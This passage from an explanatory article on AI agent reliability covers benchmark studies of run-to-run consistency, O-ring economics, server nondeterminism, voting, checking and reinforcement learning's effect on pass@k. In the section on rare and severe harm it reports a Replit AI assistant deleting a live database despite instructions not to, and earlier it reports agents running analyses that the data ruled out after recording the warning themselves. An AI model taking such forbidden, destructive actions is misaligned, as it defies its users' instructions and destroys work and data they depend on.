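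Newer models fail consistently too. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. Many of the tasks require the agent to check a condition before going on. For example, a capability index measures how well a factory's output stays within its specifications, but it is meaningful only if the process is stable. If a control chart shows that the process is unstable, the agent should look for the cause instead of calculating the index.

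On 18 tasks that required such a change of course, the 13 models took the right route in 6 of their 234 first attempts and calculated the index anyway in 216. Each model attempted each task three times. Eleven models did not get any task right all three times, and the best result was two tasks.

The tasks come in matched versions. The agent reaches the same point in each, but the data either allow the next step or rule it out. Agents acted correctly 92% of the time when the data allowed the step, but only 19% of the time when the data ruled it out. Agents with higher overall scores were not much better at stopping. Overall scores ranged from 0.379 to 0.662, but every model made the right choice in only 10 to 25% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent recorded the correct warning before it ran the forbidden analysis.

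This scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Quality-control experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% relied on invalid evidence where the agent should have stopped or changed course. On that sample, the gap between the two kinds of decision was 73 points by the automatic scoring and 25 points by the experts' judgement, so the failure is real but smaller than the first figures suggest.

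Peng and colleagues then told the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stayed at 23%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The model had evidently been able to act on the warnings before, and much of its consistent failure came from how it understood the assignment. Rerunning the agent would mostly have reproduced the failure, but a consistent failure like this can have a single cause that someone can find and correct.

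### Making an agent steadier without changing the model

The April 2026 study of computer-use agents by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that, among the six models tested, the more capable ones were also better at repeating a success. The agents worked on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, with three runs per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of tasks all three times. OpenCUA, a much weaker open model, succeeded in 22.6% of runs and solved 12.5% of tasks all three times. After one successful run, the chance that two more would succeed was therefore about 87% for Claude and 55% for OpenCUA. A more capable agent would have some advantage on this measure anyway, because it has a higher chance of success on most tasks.

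The researchers then changed the conditions but not the models. They first rewrote the instructions to state the criteria for success explicitly. Next, they had a model review earlier successful and failed runs of each task and write a plan for the agent to follow. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Clearer instructions and a plan |
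|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 61.2% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 71.3%, 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 45.4% | 68.1%, 57.6% | 71.0%, 61.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 35.7% | 55.5%, 38.2% | 56.7%, 43.5% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from vague tasks. An agent that guesses at an unstated requirement may guess right in one run and wrong in the next. With the plan, Kimi's average rose by only 1.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved every time rose by 5.3 points. This is direct evidence that an agent can become more consistent while its average ability hardly changes. The plan made Claude worse on both measures, possibly because Claude often worked through code and the reviewing model had trouble seeing the code's effects.

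Feedback during the work helped even more. A simulated user explained how each failed attempt differed from what was wanted and let the agent try again up to five times. Kimi then succeeded in all three runs on 63.4% of tasks, compared with 49.6% when it learned only that it had failed. Such feedback requires someone who knows the right result, which is realistic when a user is present but not when an agent works unattended.

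Removing randomness from token selection improved consistency less reliably. At temperature zero, with the servers' arithmetic also held fixed, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. When the researchers changed only the desktop's appearance between runs, Claude's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

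### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A run succeeded only if the model left the company's records in exactly the right state.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
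|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are the closest real example so far of Agent A and Agent B. Their averages are within a point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 did, while Kimi-K3 solved nearly all the tasks at least once. Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks in every run, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* argues that measuring consistency is most useful when success rates are about equal, as they are here.

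The results are also evidence against the idea that consistency simply follows from ability. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's average on this test fell by seven points, while the number of tasks solved every time rose from 128 to 231. Both figures rose sharply from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are also recent, released in the summer of 2026, and averaged above 50%, but there were few tasks they solved every time.

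Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers. In an audit, automatic judges flagged 10.4% of customers' replies to GPT-5.4 as inventing or contradicting facts, compared with 1.7% of replies to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, but GPT-5.4 may still have faced less predictable customers.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, running each model five times per task and giving partial credit for incomplete work. It used no simulated customers and still found large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard deviation between runs of the same task was 13.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. If only each model's best run per task counted, Claude Opus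 5.5 would lead by 80.9% to 71.4%.

The gap between what a model can do and what it does every time has therefore narrowed for some of the newest models, most clearly for GPT-6 Astra, which was also very steady in the desktop test described at the beginning. But newer and more capable models are not steadier in general. Claude Fable 5.1 had the third-highest average of the seven models in the coding test but was the least consistent. Its scores within a task had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 10.1 for Grok 4.6, the weakest model.

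## When steady output is worth more than occasional brilliance

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average on the business tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was far steadier. Which is worth more depends on how people use the results. Suppose a steady model scores 7 out of 10 for quality on every run, while an uneven model scores 10 with probability 4/7 and 3 with probability 3/7. Both average 7.

If a user takes one run, and the value of the work is proportional to its quality, the two models are worth the same on average, so variation alone does not make a model less valuable. Other uses favour one model or the other. In the table, unusable work has a value of zero.

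| How the user works | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| One run, value proportional to quality | 7 | 7 |
| One run, work below 6 is useless | 7 | 5.7 |
| One run, only work of 9 or more counts | 0 | 5.7 |
| Best of three runs, picked at no cost | 7 | 9.4 |
| User foresees each 3 and gets a 7 elsewhere | 7 | 8.7 |
| Three stages, each of which must reach 6 | succeeds every time | succeeds 19% of the time |

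The steady model wins only when poor work is useless or when several stages must all succeed. The claim that steady output is worth more than occasional brilliance therefore needs premises about the use:

- A bad run costs more than a good run gains, or it spoils the steps that follow.
- The user gets one run, not the best of many.
- The user cannot cheaply tell good runs from bad ones.
- The user cannot foresee which runs will fail.

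The premise about costs gives the steady model its advantage. The other three premises rule out ways of avoiding the uneven model's bad runs. For example, someone who could rerun a task and recognise a good result could keep running the uneven model until it produced a 10.

### What a bad run costs

For this pair, the steady model is worth more if the loss from getting a 3 instead of a 7 is more than 4/3 times the gain from getting a 10 instead of a 7. The factor is 4/3 because the uneven model produces four 10s for every three 3s. When value is proportional to quality, the loss is 4 points and the gain is 3, so the models are worth the same.

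Much routine work meets this condition. An elegant layout adds little to the value of a correct tax return, but a serious error can lead to a fine. If work below 6 is useless, the uneven model is worth 5.7, and the user would do better with a steady model that scored only 6, even though its average quality is a whole point lower.

Steady output loses its advantage where exceptional work is worth far more than good work. A company that needs one advertising slogan can throw weak ones away, and a decent slogan may be hardly more useful than a weak one. If only slogans that score at least 9 out of 10 are useful, a model that always scores 7 never produces a useful one.

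### Chains of steps

The economist Michael Kremer studied work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

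Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α sets how strongly output depends on capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after one worker does one task. Because the q's multiply, small differences in skill become large differences in output. After 20 tasks, a product keeps 82% of its value if every q is 0.99, but only 36% if every q is 0.95.

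Because success rates multiply, each improvement is also worth more when the other tasks are reliable. If the uneven model handles all three stages in the example, replacing it with a steady model at one stage raises the chance of success from 19% to 33%. If the other two stages were already reliable, the same replacement would raise it from 57% to 100%. Gans and Goldfarb apply this reasoning to machines in *O-Ring Automation* and conclude that automating one task changes the return on automating the others.

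However, Kremer's model does not by itself favour steadiness. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who always preserves 95% of the product's value, or one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. Expected output is the same for both. Likewise, the steady and uneven models both have a q of 0.7, so with either one the product keeps an average of 34% of its value after three stages.

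The steady model does better in the three-stage example because it always scores 7, which is above the cut-off of 6. If the cut-off were 8, the steady model would never succeed, while the uneven one would still succeed 19% of the time. A chain of steps increases the effect of a cut-off, whichever model the cut-off favours.

The 19% figure also depends on Kremer's assumption that mistakes are independent. If each run of the uneven model were good or bad throughout, it would complete all three stages 57% of the time. In real agents, one error can make later errors more likely, which matters most in long tasks.

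Not all work depends on every part going well. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones adds to Kremer's model a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, finds that weak links do great damage where inputs complement each other, while the most productive producers matter most where consumers can easily substitute one good for another. Someone choosing among ten slogans can discard the weak ones and use one good one, which isn't possible with the clauses of a contract because all of them have to hold.

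Inspecting earlier work before continuing can also protect a chain. Kremer describes a version of this based on Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. To finish one product with three usable stages, the steady model needs three stage runs. The next table shows how many the uneven model needs on average.

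| Inspection | Stage runs per finished product |
|---|---|
| Only at the end, starting again after a failure | 16.1 |
| After every stage, starting again after a failure | 10.2 |
| After every stage, repeating only the failed stage | 5.3 |

Repeating only the failed stage requires a saved copy of the earlier work. Without one, late mistakes destroy the most work, so in Kremer's model the most skilled workers handle the final stages. In the example, if a steady model handles one stage and the uneven model handles the other two, a finished product takes 5.8 stage runs with the steady model last and 7.9 with it first.

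### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy said each further nine takes the same amount of work. His team gained two or three in his five years at Tesla. He had a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but turning such demonstrations into a product took many more years.

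Each additional nine of reliability prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. Over 1,000 tasks, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 9, and the next nine prevents 0.9. If every nine takes the same effort, the later ones are worthwhile only where a single failure does a lot of harm. Karpathy similarly distinguishes cars and production software, which need the extra nines, from a lot of "vibe coding", in which people have a model write casual software and barely read the code. A mistake in production software can leak the personal data of millions of people.

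The claim that each nine takes equal effort is an impression from one project rather than a measurement. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same pattern for AI agents, although they note that agents would reach 100% reliability within three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line. The nines also measure how often a system succeeds, so adding them reflects greater ability as well as greater consistency.

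### One run or many

A company that runs a refund agent gets thousands of runs from it, though each customer who asks for a refund gets only one. Over 1,000 requests, the uneven model's total would nearly always be within about 3% of the steady model's 7,000 points. A company whose income is proportional to quality would therefore have no financial reason to prefer the steady model, even though the uneven one would give 43% of customers a 3. That may change once customers compare their treatment. Rabanser and colleagues point out that different answers to identical requests can damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

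A single user can often run a model many times too, because each run costs little. Someone who wants a short program can ask for three versions. Repeating a run is harder when the agent's actions affect the world. After an agent has sent an email or cancelled a booking, a second run starts from the situation the first one left. Starting again from the same point then requires a copy of the system where the agent can act without real consequences.

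Several runs help only if the user can pick a good one. Choosing at random among three runs of the uneven model still gives an average of 7.

### Telling good runs from bad ones

The best of three runs averages 9.4 because all three score 3 only 8% of the time. A user could also keep running the uneven model until it produced a 10, which would take 1.75 runs on average. If the runs themselves were free, this would beat the steady model as long as the effort of checking each result was worth less than 1.7 quality points.

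Checking does not have to be perfect. Suppose the user can rerun the uneven model at no cost until a checker approves the result. If the checker judges 80% of results correctly, the accepted work averages 8.9. At 60%, it averages 7.7, still above the steady model's 7. If work below 6 is useless, the checker must be right at least 64% of the time for the uneven model to win. The steady model's advantage therefore depends on checking being expensive or little better than guessing. Practical methods for choosing among runs also cost money and make errors.

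Mathematics offers some of the best checking available. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written checkers found no errors. One checked all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations the results depend on.

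Such a proof is an extreme case of O-ring production, because one false step can invalidate it. If each declaration had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody checked, the whole proof would be correct only 23% of the time. With a checker, the model that writes the proof can make many mistakes, because none of them ends up in the finished version. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the computer "extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am".

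Failed attempts did little harm in this work, and some were useful. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed but improved a known result about how many of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis. Several early attempts to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean with Claude also failed. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents then finished the translation in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems, about 800 of which the final proof did not need.

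Alpöge guided Claude's repeated work on the Riemann proof for months, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so the proof was not simply the luckiest of many independent runs. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, are closer to the case in which a few successes justify many failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, and that 63% of those results were full solutions.

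An average success rate of 9% would be terrible for a booking agent, but here the failures could go unpublished. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, each published result would have cost only about $1,100 to $11,000.

Some of these results were harder to check than others. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians had to read the rest. Within four days, three proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs. Even with a Lean proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Most everyday work, such as a legal letter or a travel plan, has no formal statement of what counts as correct.

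### When sameness is a fault

A user who is brainstorming wants varied results. Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that consistency is therefore not always desirable by saying that users can weight each kind of consistency to suit their purpose, or leave it out. An agent that follows the same steps every time is easier to audit, but one that tries different routes may be better at getting around obstacles.

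The objection is right about the content of ideas but not necessarily about their quality, since a brainstorming tool can offer different ideas every time that are all about equally good. Uneven quality also helps if the user can skim the ideas and keep the best. Ten ideas from the uneven model would almost certainly include one rated 10, while the steady model would offer ten different ideas all rated 7.

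Variety can also help to develop an agent that later needs to be steady, because training that rewards consistency may prevent a model from discovering better strategies. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that agents could avoid this problem by exploring different strategies during development and following one consistent plan once in use.

### Foreseeing which runs will fail

A user who knew in advance when the uneven model would produce a 3 could give those jobs to the steady model. The combination would average 8.7, better than either alone. This is possible if the failures depend on the task, as they do for Agent A, and if the user has learned which tasks cause them.

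In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe their company Answer.AI's early trial of Devin, a coding agent meant to do software work on its own. Devin did very well on its first two tasks, moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a planet tracker for a user who gave the instructions by phone. Over the month, however, it failed at 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at three, with inconclusive results on the other three.

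The team found no pattern that predicted success, and tasks similar to the early ones failed. Failures were sometimes hard to recognise. Devin produced a colour theme for a website that looked right until a team member tried to change it and found that it did nothing. Failures also wasted time. Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that does not allow it. One team member worked for several hours on Devin's attempt at a feature before giving up and writing it by hand in about 90 minutes.

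The trial illustrates the premises about cost, checking and foresight, but it does not show that Devin was inconsistent. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still be unpredictable to people who do not yet know what it can do. The team reported one result per task, so Devin might have failed at the same 14 tasks every time.

The failures were also somewhat predictable. Whitaker said that Devin could do small, well-defined tasks, but that doing them by hand was faster. *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer's account of ten tasks at the company Liquid AI, similarly records one complete success, on the simplest task, for a total cost of $212. In both trials, the successes that users could foresee were worth little. These results are nearly two years old and are weak evidence about current agents. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, cites a claim by Devin's developer, Cognition,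 that use by large companies grew 50% a month for six months.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models organisations that choose an AI system by its benchmark score. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. An organisation can therefore foresee some failures by checking its own mix of tasks before it adopts a system, and developers can help by publishing scores for each type of task.

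Scores by type of task cannot predict which runs of the same task will fail. For an agent like Agent B, a warning has to come from the run itself, for example from the agent's stated confidence. In the Princeton tests on GAIA, stated confidence had not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Reviewed and unattended work

A person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can stop a bad run from doing damage. Rabanser and colleagues call this augmentation, as opposed to automation, where the agent's output is final. They argue that an agent failing unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors partly because programmers could reject bad suggestions.

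Reviewing an AI's work takes time, and an unsteady agent can use up the time it was meant to save. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a worker who gives a step to an AI, checks the result and repeats this until it succeeds. If each attempt takes t minutes of the worker's time and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. For a worker of the same skill, this saves time only if t is less than q times the time needed to do the step by hand. The condition is the same if the worker does the step by hand after one failed attempt.

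If only the uneven model's 10s are usable, it saves time on average only when handling an attempt takes less than 57% of the time needed to do the work by hand. Devin succeeded on 15% of tasks in the Answer.AI trial, counting inconclusive results as failures. At that rate, using it for the 90-minute feature would have saved time only if handling an attempt took less than 14 minutes, but the team member spent several hours.

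More dependable agents also let people check less often. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, an AI can do several steps in a row, and a person checks only the last result. The table compares the average number of checks needed to complete three steps, assuming a failed chain restarts from the beginning.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Check after every step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
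| 57% | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Checking an agent's work every three steps instead of after each one saves no checks if the agent gets each step right 57% of the time, but saves more than half of them if it does so 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its reviewer misses one failure in five, 2% of the tasks fail unnoticed.

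### Rare and severe harm

An average score usually counts a failed run as zero, whether the agent left a task unfinished or destroyed something valuable. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. On the scale of the example, such a run would score far below zero. If one run in 1,000 scored −10,000, a model's average would fall from 7 to about −3.

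An average that reflected the true harm of each failure would include this damage. But a test of 100 runs would miss a one-in-1,000 event about 90% of the time, and people seldom agree on how many ordinary successes would make up for a lost database. The person harmed may also not be the one who benefits from the successes.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint against any worsening. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the score, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025.

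However, their safety score is itself an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits severe violations in 1% both score 0.99. Someone choosing between them needs to see the number of severe violations separately.

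Steady quality does not guarantee safety. A model could score 7 on thousands of ordinary runs and still delete a database when it meets an unusual error. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion. Removing the model's permission to delete databases eliminates that risk without testing how often it would happen.

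## Why runs differ, and what reducing the variation costs

Runs of the same task differ mainly because the model samples tokens randomly, but rounding differences on the servers also contribute. Most methods of making a model more consistent narrow the range of what it is likely to write. This can prevent bad runs, but also the unusual run that solves a problem the model normally fails.

### Variation at temperature zero

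Identical prompts can produce different text even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

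A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip running the model divides up the sums. Many engineers had blamed the chips for doing many additions in parallel, since the parts may finish in a different order each time. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation was mostly wrong, because the operations that produce a model's text give exactly the same result whenever a chip repeats them on the same data.

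The company gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers changed the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the changed version, which the engineers had not fully optimised, took 42 seconds instead of 26.

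Rounding changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 questions, and on a test of 500 problems the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the calculations reduced the standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points.

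A fully deterministic server always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so rerunning the prompt won't help if the answer is bad. Determinism is most useful to people who need to reproduce a run exactly, such as auditors, researchers and engineers looking for a fault.

### How small differences lead to different outcomes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied chance variation in 60,000 runs of coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, each with automated tests that check whether an agent has resolved it. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs per issue for each combination. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2. The scaffolds were R2E-Gym, which was also used to train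 DeepSWE-preview, and nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal program.

Each cell in the table gives the average score and the standard deviation between the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
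| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. A developer who runs the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake luck for a 2-point improvement. The researchers calculated that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

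Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. In nano-agent, the median point where two DeepSWE runs first differed was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero.

One case shows how such a difference can decide the result. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that a program could loop over its pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file that it assumed was right, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

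Most early differences don't change the outcome. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of issues on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). It failed every time on the other 47.1%, so all five runs had the same outcome on 62.6% of issues, even though their text had diverged almost immediately.

These figures also show that the issues differed greatly in difficulty. If DeepSWE had a 34.4% chance of solving each issue, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five runs (0.344^5) and 88% at least once. If all the issues had been equally hard, the standard deviation of the total scores between runs would have been 2.1 points. The measured 1.5 points implies that about half of the variance came from differences between issues and half from differences between runs of the same issue, though ten runs are too few for a precise estimate.

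### Lowering the temperature

A lower temperature favours the most likely next token, which doesn't always lead to the most likely result. Suppose a model can start a correct solution with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 20%, and a wrong solution with one token, with a probability of 40%. At temperature 1 it solves the task 60% of the time. At temperature zero it always chooses the wrong token and never solves the task. On a task where the most likely first token leads to a correct solution, temperature zero would raise the success rate to 100%.

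In the coding study, DeepSWE lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other when the temperature fell from 1.0 to zero. The other two models changed by less than 2 points, and Devstral-2's recommended temperature was already low, at 0.2. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the loss to DeepSWE benefiting from random exploration.

The lower scores were no more consistent. The standard deviation between runs stayed the same in two of the six pairings of model and scaffold and rose in the other four. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs and has a margin of error of about 25%, so some of the increases may be due to chance, but the results still give little support for using temperature zero to reduce variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had mixed results with temperature zero on desktop tasks.

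### Voting and checking

Users can also reduce variation without changing the model through majority voting, which means running the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose there is only one possible wrong answer. If a single run is right 60% of the time, a vote among five runs is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If a single run is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time. Voting makes results more consistent in both cases, but it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong.

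The right answer can win with less than half the votes when the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-5 did on many bugs in Mehta's tests. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Two correct patches for a bug rarely match, so a simple vote cannot choose between them.

In best-of-n, a checker picks one result from n runs. With a perfect checker, the success rate equals pass@n. DeepSWE's success rate in R2E-Gym would rise from 34.4% to 52.9% with five runs. Stopping at the first success would save some runs, but the 47.1% of issues that no run solves would still use all five, so the average would be at least about 2.9 runs per issue.

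This method does not always make results steadier. If a model fails a task nine times out of ten, the outcome is fairly predictable. With five checked attempts, it succeeds 41% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Success becomes dependable only with many more attempts (99.5% with 50).

Checkers' mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks, where there are many bad results to accept by accident. Suppose a checker approves 95% of good results and 10% of bad ones. The user runs the model up to five times and takes the first result the checker approves, or gets no approved result if it rejects all five.

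| Chance that a single run succeeds | Success with a perfect checker | Success with this checker | Wrong result approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 93% | 6% |
| 10% | 41% | 33% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 40% |

On the hardest of these tasks, an approved result is wrong about ten times as often as it is right. More attempts won't improve that ratio, because each new attempt is far more likely to produce a bad result that passes than a good one. The table also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If an agent keeps submitting the same wrong patch and the tests don't cover that error, every attempt will pass.

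### Reinforcement learning and the best of many runs

Many developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each training problem several times, and an automatic checker marks the answers. Training then makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong attempts less likely, which directly raises pass@1.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute over what happens to pass@k. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The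 base models could also already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

One objection is that a base model with enough attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirmed the original pattern for final answers. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model still scored highly, even when several checks all had to approve the reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes penalising guessing by counting a problem as solved only if a set share of attempts succeed. It finds that this changes the ranking of training methods.

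Guessing is probably not the whole explanation, however. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

A more serious objection is statistical. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine publicly released models against their base models. A crossover counted as real only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Only one model met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. But these tests could easily have missed a small effect. For one model, a test of that size had only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss.

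Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached it in 30.6% of attempts and the trained version in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at this limit but clearly crossed at 32,000 tokens.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real crossovers for two small models but no clear loss for two larger ones. One of the small models, DeepScaleR, gained 7.6 points with a single attempt and lost 2.0 points with 128 attempts. It failed every attempt at 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and solved only about 12 that the base model never had.

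Training made some hard problems harder, but not others. Another model's base version had solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On the problems it could no longer solve, it usually repeated the same wrong answer. In one case it answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, although the right answer was 179/250. Even when its reasoning reached the step that leads to the right answer, the model then rejected that step.

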